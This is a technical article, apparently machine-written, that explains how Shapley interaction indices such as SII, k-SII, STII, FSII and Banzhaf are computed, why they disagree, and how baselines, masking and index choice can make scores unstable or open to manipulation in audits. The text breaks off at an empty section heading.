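# Instability and manipulability of Shapley-based interaction explanations

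## How Shapley interaction scores are computed

Shapley-based interaction explanations are scores for how much groups of inputs jointly contribute to a machine-learning model's output. The inputs may be columns of a table, words of a sentence or patches of an image. The scores are based on a rule from cooperative game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Machine-learning researchers adopted the rule to divide a prediction among its inputs, mostly through the SHAP family of methods, and later extended it from single inputs to pairs and larger groups.

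Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) observe in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that people in lending, healthcare and public services treat explanations of this kind as authoritative, using them to justify outcomes to those affected, guide human review and demonstrate regulatory compliance. These uses rely on the scores being fairly stable and free from manipulation. Individual steps in the calculation make both conditions unsafe to assume.

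### Players, coalitions and the value function

A player is one input unit that can be present or absent, such as a column, a word or a phrase. A coalition is a subset of players treated as present while the rest are masked. Most models cannot run on an input with missing parts, so masking a player means replacing it, and the replacement is called the baseline. The value function, v, assigns each coalition a number, usually the model's output on the partly masked input.

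A credit model might assess an applicant who wants a 48-month loan. To get v for the coalition that contains only the loan duration, Hwang and colleagues keep the applicant's 48 months, fill the other columns from a row of background data, and run the model. They do this for each background row and average the predictions. With 100 background rows (a common choice), each coalition requires 100 predictions. If the model puts this applicant's risk of default at 0.80, and the average is 0.30 when every column comes from the background, the explanation divides the difference of 0.50 among the columns.

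For text, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example sentence "He is a green hand." Each word is a player, and a special mask token replaces each absent word. Here v is the log-odds of the correct next token, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the language model gives that token. A probability of 0.5 gives a v of 0, and 0.9 gives about 2.2. In the paper's multiple-choice experiments, only the words of the question and the options are players, and the formatting around them stays in place.

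An interaction between two words is an effect on the model's output that appears when both are present and vanishes when either is removed. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (Li and Zhang, 2023) illustrates this with "green hand", which means a beginner, though neither word has that meaning alone. Interactions also occur in tabular data. *shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of latitude and longitude, which each provide some information about a house but give its location only together. Scores for single words or columns have to split such an effect between the members of the group, after which there is no way to tell that it was joint.

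### A game with three words

In a small invented example, the sentence is "She is a new green hand" and the players are the words "new", "green" and "hand". The function v measures how strongly a model's output indicates that the sentence is about a beginner. The three players form eight possible coalitions.

| Words present | v | Möbius coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| green | 0 | 0 |
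| hand | 0 | 0 |
| new | 2 | 2 |
| green, hand | 4 | 4 |
| green, new | 2 | 0 |
| hand, new | 4 | 2 |
| green, hand, new | 5 | −3 |

The Shapley value of a player i is the average of what i adds to v, taken over all the coalitions T that i could join. For n players, with t the number of players in T:

φ(i) = Σ over T without i of ( t! (n − t − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(T with i) − v(T) )

The fraction is the probability that exactly the players of T come before i if all n players arrive in random order. For three players it is 1/3 when T is empty, 1/6 when T has one member and 1/3 when it has two. "Green" adds 0 to the empty coalition, 4 to "hand", 0 to "new" and 1 to the other two together, so its Shapley value is 0/3 + 4/6 + 0/6 + 1/3 = 1. The same calculation gives 2 each for "hand" and "new". The three values add up to 5, which is v(all players) minus v(no players). This property, called efficiency,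 is a large part of the appeal of Shapley values because it means the scores account for the whole output.

Consider a different model, in which "green" always adds 1, "hand" always adds 2 and "new" always adds 2, whatever else is in the sentence. Its Shapley values are also 1, 2 and 2, so its single-word scores are identical to those of the game above, even though "green" has no effect in that game unless "hand" is also present. *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players* (Grabisch and Roubens, 1999) makes the general criticism that a Shapley value gives the average worth a player brings but doesn't show why that worth is large.

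The discrete derivative is the tool that separates the two models. For a pair i and j, and a coalition T that contains neither, it is

Δ(i, j | T) = v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T)

The derivative is what the pair adds to T, minus what each member would add separately. A positive value means synergy, a negative value means redundancy, and zero means the two effects add in this context. For "green" and "hand" with "new" masked, the derivative is 4 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 4. With "new" present, it falls to 5 − 2 − 4 + 2 = 1, because "new" has already pushed the model towards the beginner reading. In the additive model, all these derivatives are zero.

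The discrete derivative for "hand" and "new" depends on whether "green" is present. With "green" masked, it is 4 − 0 − 2 + 0 = 2, which reflects synergy, since a "new hand" is a novice worker. With "green" present, it is 5 − 4 − 2 + 0 = −1, which makes the two words redundant. Any single score for the pair has to average over these conflicting values.

The Möbius coefficient avoids averaging by assigning to each set only what its smaller subsets leave unexplained. For a set S with s members:

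a(S) = Σ over T inside S of (−1)^(s − t) × v(T)

For a pair, this is the discrete derivative with all other words masked, so "green, hand" gets 4. For all three words it is 5 − 4 − 2 − 4 + 0 + 0 + 2 − 0 = −3. The negative sign means that the three cues overlap. The smaller sets contribute 2 + 4 + 2 = 8, but the model's output is only 5. The coefficients of all the subsets of a coalition always sum to v for that coalition. For "hand, new", they sum to 0 + 2 + 2 = 4.

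This exactness holds for any v, even one filled with random numbers, so it is not evidence that a model "contains" the interactions in the list. Li and Zhang acknowledged that the coefficients might be only a mathematical transformation and looked for stronger evidence. The neural networks they trained typically had about 20 to 80 sizable coefficients per input, with the rest near zero, and similar sets appeared across inputs and across networks. They also found exceptions, and present the result as an empirical regularity without a proof that it must occur.

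### The Shapley interaction index

An interaction index is a rule that turns v into scores for sets of players. The number of players in a set is the order of the interaction, so a pair has order 2. The oldest index in the Shapley family is the Shapley interaction index, or SII, which Grabisch and Roubens characterised in 1999. It is a weighted average of discrete derivatives over every context T in which the set S could find itself:

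SII(S) = Σ over T outside S of ( t! (n − t − s)! / (n − s + 1)! ) × Δ(S | T)

The weights come from the same random arrival order as before, except that the members of S arrive together. Grabisch and Roubens proved that this is the only index that is linear in v, gives no interaction to a player who always adds the same amount, does not depend on how the players are labeled, links larger sets to smaller ones by a recursive rule, and equals the Shapley value for single players.

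In the three-word game, each pair has two contexts, each with weight 1/2. "Green, hand" scores (4 + 1) / 2 = 2.5, "hand, new" scores (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5, and "green, new" scores (0 − 3) / 2 = −1.5. "Hand, new" therefore appears weakly synergistic, even though its interaction changes sign with the context, and "green, new" appears clearly redundant, even though its Möbius coefficient is 0.

Grabisch and Roubens also relate the two kinds of score: the SII of S is the sum of a(T) / (t − s + 1) over all sets T that contain S. For "green, hand", this gives 4 + (−3) / 2 = 2.5. Much of the recent evidence on language models, including that of Qin and colleagues, concerns Möbius coefficients and close variants of them. This evidence bears only loosely on SII, because unstable Möbius coefficients can make SII unstable, but changes in them can also cancel in the sum. For example, if the coefficient of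 "green, hand" rose by 1 and that of the triple fell by 2, the SII of the pair would still be 2.5.

SII does not satisfy efficiency once the scores include pairs. The single-word scores already add up to 5, and the three pair scores add another 1.5. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) note in *Faith-Shap* that efficiency would hold only if all the higher-order scores summed to zero. Several proposed alternatives, including k-SII, the Shapley-Taylor index (STII) and the Faithful Shapley index (FSII), restore the correct total, each by dividing the same effects differently.

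### Why exact scores need 2^n model runs

Computing an exact SII for even one pair requires v for all 2^n coalitions. The formula sums over every context T outside the pair, and each context needs four values of v, one for each combination of pair members present and absent. Together, these cover each coalition exactly once. *SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) rewrites the index as a single weighted sum over all coalitions, and for SII none of the weights is zero, so no coalition can be skipped. The same 2^n values can be reused for every other pair and triple.

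The weights are also very uneven. With 16 players, a pair has 16,384 possible contexts. The context with all the other players masked and the context with all of them present each get 1/15 of the total weight, while each context with half of them present gets 1/51,480. A near-empty input, which may be unlike anything in the training data, can therefore change the score a lot.

Sixteen players require 65,536 values of v. Qin and colleagues use a multiple-choice question about egg-laying animals as an example, with 13 words as players, which requires 8,192 values for each version of the prompt. For tabular data, these counts must also be multiplied by the number of background rows. Hwang and colleagues report that explaining 9,000 applicants in a ten-column credit dataset, using all 1,024 coalitions and 100 background rows, took about 24 hours on one data-centre GPU. They computed single-feature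 scores, but pair scores would use the same model outputs.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) evaluates all coalitions only up to 25 players, which is already 33.5 million coalitions. Models built from decision trees are an exception, because their structure allows exact scores without enumerating every coalition. The same team also explained how CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, scored image-caption pairs with roughly 60 to 72 players each. Sixty players have more than a quintillion coalitions, and the experiment used limits of 1,000 to 100,000 model calls. So for most language inputs of realistic length, the published score is an estimate from a tiny sample of coalitions.

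### Estimation error, changed questions and concealment

Two explanations of the same decision may disagree because at least one is a poor estimate. In this case v and the index are fixed, so there is one correct answer and the estimates scatter around it. A larger query budget, meaning more masked inputs to run the model on, should bring the estimates closer together.

Two scores may also disagree because they measure different things. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) breaks explanations of this type into three choices: how the method removes features, which behaviour of the model it analyses, and how it summarises each feature's influence. Changing any of these choices changes the exact score. Retraining the model or rewording the prompt also changes it, because either gives a new v. Qin and colleagues found that changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the formatting around one question moved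 the score of the group "NOT, lay, eggs, dogs" from 0.52 to −0.06. They had evaluated every coalition, so more computation would not have brought the two scores closer.

Which case applies depends on the target the explainer has declared, and people often don't state one. Hwang and colleagues describe a loan applicant, Alice, whom a model rejects with high confidence. In one SHAP run, the top factors are her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In a second run on the same model and application, they are her savings, checking account and credit history. The runs drew different background rows. If the declared target is the score against the full training data, both runs are noisy estimates of it and the disagreement is estimation error. If the target is the score against whichever 100 rows the software happened to load, each run may be close to correct, but the two runs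 have different targets. These are single-feature scores, but interaction scores have the same problem because they are computed from the same v.

Concealment is deliberate. The audited party (the organisation that built or runs the model) may choose or construct the model, the background data or the settings so that an auditor sees little sign of a sensitive feature such as gender. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier demonstrations that SHAP and a similar method, LIME, are open to this kind of attack. A concealing explanation can be identical on every run, with many model evaluations and almost no estimation error, so repeating the calculation is a good test for noise but nearly useless for detecting deliberate concealment.

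### Measures of stability

Krishna and colleagues asked 25 data scientists what they count as disagreement between two explanations. Of these, 21 mentioned different top features, 19 mentioned a different direction of effect, and 18 mentioned a different order among the top features. Three measures match these answers fairly closely.

- Sign agreement is the share of the compared scores that have the same sign in both explanations.
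- Rank correlation measures, from −1 to 1, how far two explanations put the scores in the same order of size.
- Overlap of the top-scoring sets is the share of the highest-scoring items that the two explanations have in common.

Papers measure agreement between explanations in different ways, which affects the numbers. If two top-five lists have four items in common, Krishna and colleagues divide by five and get an overlap of 0.8, while the Jaccard measure divides by the six items that appear in either list and gives 0.67. For sign agreement, Krishna and colleagues count the features that appear in both top lists with the same sign and divide by the length of the list, so the figure falls when the lists differ even if no sign has changed. Some studies of interactions instead compare the salient interactions, those whose absolute score exceeds a threshold. Qin and colleagues set the threshold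 at 0.1 after rescaling the scores so that their absolute values run from 0 to 1, and Li and Zhang set it at 5% of the largest score.

The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion about stability. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compares single-feature SHAP rankings over 190 pairs of training seeds. A linear model was the most stable by rank correlation over all 47 features, at 0.92, while two tree-based models scored between 0.76 and 0.79. The tree-based models were the most stable by Jaccard overlap of the top five features, at 0.80 and 0.76. The paper's explanation is that the trees give near-zero scores to many features, and the order among those is mostly noise.

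Sign agreement can also overstate how well explanations match. *Measurable Does Not Imply Transportable* (2026), an audit of model explanations in multi-year field trials, reports one comparison with a rank correlation of −0.70 and no overlap in the top five. Its sign agreement is still 0.55, but random signs would give about 0.5.

All of these measures can be applied to interactions by treating each pair or triple as an item in the list, but the lists get much longer. Forty-seven features make 1,081 pairs. If most of those pairs score close to zero, as the sparsity results suggest, rank correlation over the full list will largely reflect the order of negligible scores. Chance overlap also becomes less likely. Two random top-three lists drawn from eight columns share about one item on average, whereas two random top-five lists drawn from 1,081 pairs will almost never share any. One shared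 item is therefore some evidence of a common signal among the pairs, but almost none in the table with eight columns.

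## How different indices divide the same effect

In the three-word game, the Möbius coefficient of "green, hand, new" is −3. A report that stops at pairs has no score for a three-word effect, so the −3 must be divided among the other scores for them to add up to the output of 5. STII gives a third of it to each pair, so "green, hand" scores 4 − 1 = 3. k-SII and FSII give half of it to each pair and add 0.5 to each single word, so "green, hand" scores 2.5. Both sets of scores add up to 5.

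These indices essentially differ in how they distribute Möbius coefficients to lower orders (*Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, 2025), so they agree when there are none to distribute. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) proved in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that k-SII, STII and FSII give identical scores when the model has no effects above the reported order and background data fill the masked columns.

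### The sharing rules

The shapiq software library of Muschalik and colleagues offers SII, k-SII, STII, FSII and the Banzhaf interaction index, and the user has to pick one. All five are linear in v, treat interchangeable players alike, and give no interaction to a player who never changes the output. For single players, adding efficiency to these three axioms leaves only the Shapley value. Tsai and colleagues stress that the four axioms don't determine a unique index for pairs and larger sets. k-SII, STII and FSII satisfy all four and still differ, so each index needs some further rule.

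**SII** gives single players their Shapley values and derives the scores of larger sets recursively from those of smaller ones. A set S with s members receives 1/(t − s + 1) of every effect that requires all t members of a larger set T containing S. S receives this share even when the report lists T separately, so the same effect counts several times.

**The Banzhaf interaction index** averages the discrete derivatives, giving every context the same weight, 1/2^(n − s). It follows the same recursive rule as SII but replaces the link to Shapley values with a merging rule. If players i and j merge into one, the merged player's interaction with any other set must equal the sum of i's and j's interactions with that set. The index does not satisfy efficiency.

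**k-SII**, which Bordt and von Luxburg introduced as n-Shapley values, repairs SII step by step. It starts from the ordinary Shapley values, which already have the right total. At order 2, each pair gets its SII, and each player gives up half the SII of every pair it belongs to. Since a pair has two members, the total stays the same. For a set S below the reported order k, the general step is

k-SII at order k = k-SII at order k − 1 + B(k − s) × Σ SII(S with K),

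where the sum runs over all sets K of k − s other players. The numbers B are the Bernoulli numbers, a standard sequence that begins B(1) = −1/2 and B(2) = 1/6. Sets with exactly k members keep their SII.

**STII** gives each set below the reported order k only its own Möbius coefficient. It divides every larger effect equally among the k-member sets inside it, so a set of k players scores the sum of a(T) / C(t, k) over all T that contain it, where C(t, k) is the number of k-member subsets of T. The extra axiom, interaction distribution, requires that larger effects add nothing below order k. So when k is 2, a single player's score is v(i) − v(none), the effect of showing the model that input with everything else masked.

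**FSII** comes from a regression. The analyst looks for scores E(S), for sets of up to k players, whose sums reproduce v as closely as possible:

minimise Σ over T of μ(T) × ( v(T) − Σ over S inside T of E(S) )²

The weight μ(T) is proportional to (n − 1) / ( C(n, t) × t × (n − t) ). The fit must be exact for the empty and full coalitions, which guarantees efficiency. Tsai and colleagues proved that FSII is the only index of this regression type that satisfies all four axioms. With k = 1, FSII gives the ordinary Shapley values.

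The table covers explanations that stop at pairs. For an effect that needs t players (t ≥ 3), it shows the share that goes to each pair and each single player among them. *InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) lists these shares for effects of up to 20 players, except for the Banzhaf shares, which follow from the index's definition.

| Index | Share for each pair | Share for each player |
|---|---|---|
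| SII | 1/(t − 1) | 1/t |
| k-SII | 1/(t − 1) | −(t − 2)/(2t) |
| STII | 2/(t(t − 1)) | 0 |
| FSII | 6/(t(t + 1)) | −2(t − 2)/(t(t + 1)) |
| Banzhaf | 1/2^(t − 2) | 1/2^(t − 1) |

With t = 3, k-SII and FSII coincide, so it takes an effect of at least four players to separate them.

### One effect of four players

Suppose a model's output rises by 1 when players A, B, C and D are all present, and otherwise does not change. Four-player effects like this occur in language models, such as the one for the group "NOT, lay, eggs, dogs" in the experiments of Qin and colleagues. A report up to order 2 has to describe the effect with ten scores, one for each of the six pairs and four single players.

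The discrete derivative of A and B is 1 if C and D are both present and 0 otherwise. SII averages this derivative over random orders in which A and B arrive as one unit. They come last in a third of those orders, so the pair scores 1/3. The Banzhaf index weights all contexts equally, and C and D are both present in a quarter of them, so the pair scores 1/4. STII divides the effect equally among the six pairs, giving each 1/6. For individual players, k-SII takes the Shapley value of 1/4 and subtracts half the total SII of the player's three pairs, which leaves 1/4 − 1/2 = −1/4.

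| Index | Each pair | Each player | Total of the ten scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-SII | 1/3 | −1/4 | 6/3 − 4/4 = 1 |
| STII | 1/6 | 0 | 6/6 = 1 |
| FSII | 3/10 | −1/5 | 18/10 − 8/10 = 1 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4 | 1/8 | 6/4 + 4/8 = 2 |
| SII | 1/3 | 1/4 | 6/3 + 4/4 = 3 |

No player in this model lowers the output. The single-player scores of −1/4 under k-SII are negative only because they offset pair scores that add up to 2. This offset grows with the number of players in the effect. For a ten-player effect of size 1, the k-SII pair scores add up to 5 and the single-player scores to −4. Someone who looked only at the single-player scores would think that all ten players lower the output.

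Now suppose the model also adds 0.28 whenever two other players, E and F, are both present. This is a pure pair effect, and all five indices give the pair exactly 0.28. Under k-SII and FSII, the six pairs from the four-player effect score 0.33 and 0.30 respectively, so the pair E and F ranks seventh, outside a top-five list. Under STII and Banzhaf, those six pairs score 0.17 and 0.25, so E and F rank first. With a salience threshold of 0.2, one pair is salient under STII and seven are under each of the other indices. All of these scores are exact, so a larger query budget would not change them. If A were a sensitive feature, the choice of index would also determine whether A appears in the top-ranked pair.

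Scores can also depend on the highest order reported. If the analyst includes triples, the score of A and B changes from 1/3 to −1/6 under k-SII, from 3/10 to −1/5 under FSII, and from 1/6 to 0 under STII. The triples now receive most of the effect, and under k-SII and FSII the negative pair scores offset part of what the triples receive. At order 4, all three indices give 1 to the full group and 0 to every smaller group. A k-SII or FSII pair score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the highest order reported, and two such scores are comparable only if that order is the same. SII and Banzhaf scores do not depend on it.

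### Disagreement about the sign

Tsai and colleagues constructed a game in which some indices give pairs a positive interaction and others a negative one. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. When at least two are present, each person adds 1 to the payoff, and each pair subtracts a small penalty p for the chance that they fail to cooperate. With p = 0.1, the definitions give every pair an interaction of +0.1 under STII, 0 under SII and k-SII, −0.091 under FSII and −0.114 under Banzhaf.

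Tsai and colleagues argue that the right score is close to −0.1, because each pair lowers the payoff by about that much in any sizable group. They blame STII's positive score on its treatment of single players. A person working alone produces nothing, so STII gives every individual 0, and the whole payoff of 5.5 has to go to the 55 pairs. This complaint is reasonable if the reader cares about large teams. However, the rule that nobody can produce anything alone is also a strong interaction, and an analyst interested in it could defend a positive score.

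The more general argument for FSII is fidelity. *TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) calls it the principled choice when fidelity matters, because its scores approximate v as closely as a report of that order can. In the four-player example, the output is 0 when three of the four players are present, but the relevant scores add up to 0.3 under FSII, 0.25 under k-SII and 0.5 under STII. Over all partly masked inputs, weighted as in the regression, the mean squared error is 0.050 for FSII, 0.053 for k-SII and 0.098 for STII. FSII has the lowest error by construction, but its advantage over k-SII is negligible here.

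Which fit is best also depends on the weighting, which favours nearly empty and nearly full coalitions. Tsai and colleagues show that if every coalition has equal weight, the best fit is another index, Faithful Banzhaf. It gives each pair in the four-player effect 1/4 and each player −1/4, and it does not satisfy efficiency.

### How much the indices disagree on trained models

Few studies appear to have measured how often these indices disagree on trained models, and the clear reversals above come from constructed games. There is indirect evidence, because only effects above the reported order can make the indices disagree. Bordt and von Luxburg measured the average number of features per effect, weighted by effect size, in several kinds of classifier and found that it varied a lot. A random forest trained to predict income relied on effects among very many features. So did nearest-neighbour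 classifiers, even though they were often less accurate than a model with no interactions.

Enouen and Liu note that models built only from single-feature and pair effects often match the best accuracy on tabular data, but they found a large accuracy gap on a bird-recognition task with images. This suggests that the choice of index at order 2 will often matter little for a credit table and more for images or text, although a tabular model can still use high-order effects even if it could be as accurate without them.

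Anyone who has the values of v can check how the indices differ, because each index is a different weighted sum of those values. Kim and Lee's algorithm computes FSII from the roughly one million coalition values of a 20-column table in under ten seconds. When there are too many players to evaluate every coalition, Thies and colleagues fit a tree-based model to a sample of outputs and use formulas to compute both STII and FSII from it. Comparing indices therefore requires no extra runs of the audited model, and a report that gives only one index omits a check that takes little computation.

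### AND and OR parts in language models

Many studies of language models report both AND and OR interactions, which adds a choice about how to divide an effect between them. Möbius coefficients describe AND interactions, which require every member of a group to be present, and they are clumsy when words are interchangeable. In "This movie is boring and disappointing", an example from *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024), either adjective is enough to signal a bad review. If either adjective alone lowers the score by 1 and adding the other changes nothing, the Möbius coefficients are −1 for each word and +1 for the pair. Four interchangeable words would produce 15 nonzero coefficients, but a single OR interaction, which applies when at least one member of the group is present, covers the same effect.

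To use both kinds, researchers split the output for every coalition T into two parts:

v_and(T) = v(T)/2 + γ(T)  and  v_or(T) = v(T)/2 − γ(T)

The AND scores are the Möbius coefficients of v_and. The OR score of a set S comes from v_or with the roles of present and masked players reversed:

I_or(S) = −Σ over T inside S of (−1)^(s − t) × v_or(all players except T)

Each coalition T has one free number, γ(T). Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, prove that the resulting scores reproduce the model's output on every masked input. The proof holds for any choice of γ, so a perfect match with the model does not support one split over another. They choose the γ values that minimise the sum of the absolute AND and OR scores, which favours short lists of interactions. For ten words per prompt, this means fitting 1,024 values of γ to 1,024 model outputs. They also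 let the fit ignore noise in each output of up to 1% of the difference between the outputs for the full and fully masked prompts.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the ambiguity with a function of five yes-or-no inputs that has three AND terms and one OR term, each of size 1. Writing the same function with only AND terms takes six of them. The sparsity criterion works here because it selects the version with the smaller total, 4 rather than 6.

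In simpler cases, comparing the sums of absolute scores can fail to decide between descriptions. Suppose two words each add 1 to a model's output, independently of each other. The obvious description has two single-word effects of 1, so its absolute scores add up to 2. An AND interaction of 1 plus an OR interaction of 1 gives the same outputs, since only the OR applies when one word is present (output 1) and both interactions apply when both words are present (output 2). These absolute scores also add up to 2, so the criterion cannot choose between a description with no interactions and one with two.

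Chen and colleagues also measured the effect on a trained model. They fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to classify the sentiment of film reviews, then extracted the 100 strongest interactions of each type twice for the same sentence, changing only the starting values of γ. The two sets overlapped by only 21%. This measures the split, not how far SII and STII would disagree on the same sentence.

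They attribute the result to different local minima with similar totals. This explanation needs qualifying. Each interaction is a linear function of the γ values, so the sum of their absolute values is convex, and all local minima of a convex function have the same value. The two runs therefore either reached different splits with equal totals, as in the two-word example, or stopped before reaching a minimum. Longer optimisation would help only in the second case.

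As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose extracting interactions from several models trained for the same task and favouring those that the models share. In their tests, this increased the overlap between the interactions extracted from different models. This is a drawback for audits, however, because the explanation of one model then depends on which other models the analyst used.

The single-model criterion is still common. Lou and colleagues, Qin and colleagues, and *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) all use it. In the prompt-sensitivity results, some of the drop in the score of "NOT, lay, eggs, dogs" after a formatting change could therefore come from a different split. Extracting the interactions several times from the unchanged prompt would show how much the score varies because of the split alone. SII, k-SII, STII, FSII and Banzhaf scores do not have this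 problem, since they depend only on v.

### When the question determines the index

A common reply is that the indices don't conflict, because they correspond to different questions. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Dimensions of Power* for scores given to single players and to fixed groups. They write that an index reveals only the changes it is designed to detect, so the user has to be clear about the question before choosing one. In their example, a group may have a high score because its members have a strong joint effect or because it contains several features that are important individually, and a score for the group as a unit does not distinguish the two.

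The same reasoning applies to interaction indices when the purpose is specific enough. FSII suits an engineer who wants to predict how the output will change as inputs are removed, because its scores are fitted to predict this. Someone who wants to know how much one input changes another's contribution, on average over all contexts, needs SII or Banzhaf. SII gives equal weight to each context size, while Banzhaf gives equal weight to each individual context. STII suits a reader who wants single-input scores that exclude effects involving several inputs. The choice does not matter if effects above the reported order are negligible, which the analyst can check.

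Audit questions are usually less specific. For example, "Does the model use age and postcode together?" leaves open which contexts count and how to treat an effect that also needs income and occupation. All five indices are defensible ways to answer it, and a lender could choose the one with the lowest score for that pair without misreporting anything. The reply explains why the scores differ, but the auditor still has to choose an index, preferably before anyone has seen the scores.

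In the six-player example with a threshold of 0.2, accepting only the pairs that every index marks as salient would keep E and F but discard every pair from the four-player effect, which is more than three times as large. Raising the reported order to 4 would show both effects correctly under k-SII, STII and FSII, but the report would grow from 21 rows to 56. For the 13-word question about egg-laying animals, it would grow from 91 rows to 1,092.

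## Masked values, feature encodings and output scales

All five indices start from the same list of coalition values. To produce that list, the analyst chooses what replaces an absent feature, which scale to measure the output on and how to encode each column. These choices can reverse the sign of a pair's score or make the score zero, even for the same index and applicant.

### Filling in an absent feature

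Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, distinguish three value functions. For an applicant x, a model f and a coalition T of present features, they are:

- Baseline: v(T) is f with x's values on T and one fixed set of values b everywhere else.
- Marginal: v(T) is the average of f with x's values on T and the values of a random background row everywhere else.
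- Conditional: v(T) is the average of f over people who share x's values on T.

The earlier credit example used marginal masking. When only the 48-month loan duration is present, baseline masking might instead fill in the average income, and conditional masking would fill in the incomes of people who also have 48-month loans.

| Value function | Model runs per coalition | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
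| Baseline | 1 | Scores depend on the choice of b |
| Marginal | 1 per background row | Creates combinations that may never occur |
| Conditional | 1 per draw | Needs an estimated distribution for each coalition |

A report that uses the name SHAP may mean either conditional or marginal Shapley values. According to *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019), SHAP's original definition was conditional, but the standard software computes the marginal version because it draws replacement values for absent features without regard to the features that are present.

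A marginal interaction score is the average of the baseline scores obtained by using each background row as the baseline. Problems with single baselines therefore carry over to marginal scores, although averaging may reduce them.

### How a baseline changes a pair's score

For the model f = x1 × x2 and the input (1, 1), the pair's interaction score is 1 with the baseline (0, 0), because the output is 0 unless both features are present. With the baseline (1, 0), the score falls to 0, because masking x1 no longer changes the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) uses this model to show that the same change of baseline moves the single-feature attributions of integrated gradients, a related method, from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1). Shapley values change in the same way.

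With the baseline (2, 0), the output is 0 when both features are masked, 0 when only x1 is present, 2 when only x2 is present and 1 when both are present. The pair's interaction score is now 1 − 0 − 2 + 0 = −1. In general, the score is (x1 − b1) × (x2 − b2), which is negative whenever one value is above its baseline and the other is below. If the background data consisted of the rows (0, 0) and (2, 0), the marginal score would be the average of 1 and −1, which is 0, and the features would appear not to interact.

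The SII of two features can also depend on the baseline of a third. *Representable but Unlearned* (2026) considers the model θ × a × b × (1 − z) at a = b = z = 1. While z is 1, the output is 0 for any a and b. But an all-zeros baseline sets z to 0 whenever z is absent, so the output becomes θ × a × b in those cases, and the SII of a and b is θ/2. If the baseline for z were 1, the SII would be 0.

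An all-zeros baseline is also risky because the meaning of zero may be arbitrary, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out for linear models. Suppose a dataset codes women as 0 and men as 1. Masking gender with a zero leaves a woman's input unchanged, so gender and every interaction containing it score exactly 0 for every woman. The mean baseline avoids this, but it might fill in a gender of 0.4, which nobody in the data has.

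For text, a fully masked sentence is not necessarily neutral. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues gave a sentiment model the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The model scored it 0.812 on a scale from −1 to 1, but scored the fully masked version 0.536. The word and pair scores therefore divide up only the difference of 0.276 and leave most of the positive output unexplained.

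### Looking for a correct baseline

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argue in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* that the best baseline is the one that produces the fewest sizable Möbius coefficients. Their example is the function w(p − 2)(q − 3) at p = 3 and q = 4. With the baseline (2, 3), masking either input makes the product 0, so the only nonzero coefficient is w, for the pair. Changing only the baseline, to (1, 1), makes the pair's coefficient six times as large, at 6w, and adds coefficients of 2w for the empty set, −4w for p and −3w for q.

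They also masked random patches of 20 handwritten digits (MNIST) and 20 small photographs (CIFAR-10). They then measured how much interaction strength remained or newly appeared (lower is better), relative to the original image and after subtracting the level found in white noise.

| Masking | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Conditional | 0.38 | 0.40 |
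| Learned baseline | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The mean baseline did much better than zero on the digits but worse on the photographs, so neither is a safe default. The learned baseline did best, as expected, because the method fits it to reduce interactions. Preferring the baseline with the fewest interactions is a reasonable tie-breaker when nothing else favours one baseline, but it is awkward in an audit meant to find interactions.

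*OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains models of physical systems, recommends reporting the baseline with the scores. A baseline of zero means "no heat" in one of its simulations but blocks the flow of fluid in another. The paper warns that maps of scores from different baselines need not be correlated.

Summary measures may be less sensitive to how tokens are masked. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) measures how far models that take both images and text rely on the text alone. Over 100 samples, the alternative masking methods produced rankings similar to the default's, with rank correlations of at least 0.947. But each sample was ranked by one overall number, so the scores of individual token pairs could still have changed a lot.

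### Estimation accuracy under different baselines

One test of baselines on pair scores, in *TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026), is easy to misread. The paper presents an estimator for graph networks, which take graphs such as molecules as input. The estimator fits a compact approximation to v and computes the scores from that. Heidari and Rabusseau tested it on 30 small molecules per baseline, treating each atom as a player, and compared its estimates with exact scores by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional.

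For pairs, the similarity between the estimates and the exact scores under the same baseline was 0.87 with the mean baseline, 0.88 with zeros and 0.72 with ones. The exact scores under the mean and zero baselines could be completely different and still give similarities this high, so the test provides no evidence that those two sets of exact scores agree.

It does suggest that the baseline affects how hard pair scores are to estimate. With a baseline of ones, the model's outputs varied about 30 times as much across coalitions as with the other baselines. The approximation fitted v best with this baseline, explaining 99% of the variance, but its pair scores were the least accurate. Single-atom scores were accurate with every baseline, with similarities of at least 0.976, so checking only those would not have revealed the errors in the pair scores.

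### Correlated features

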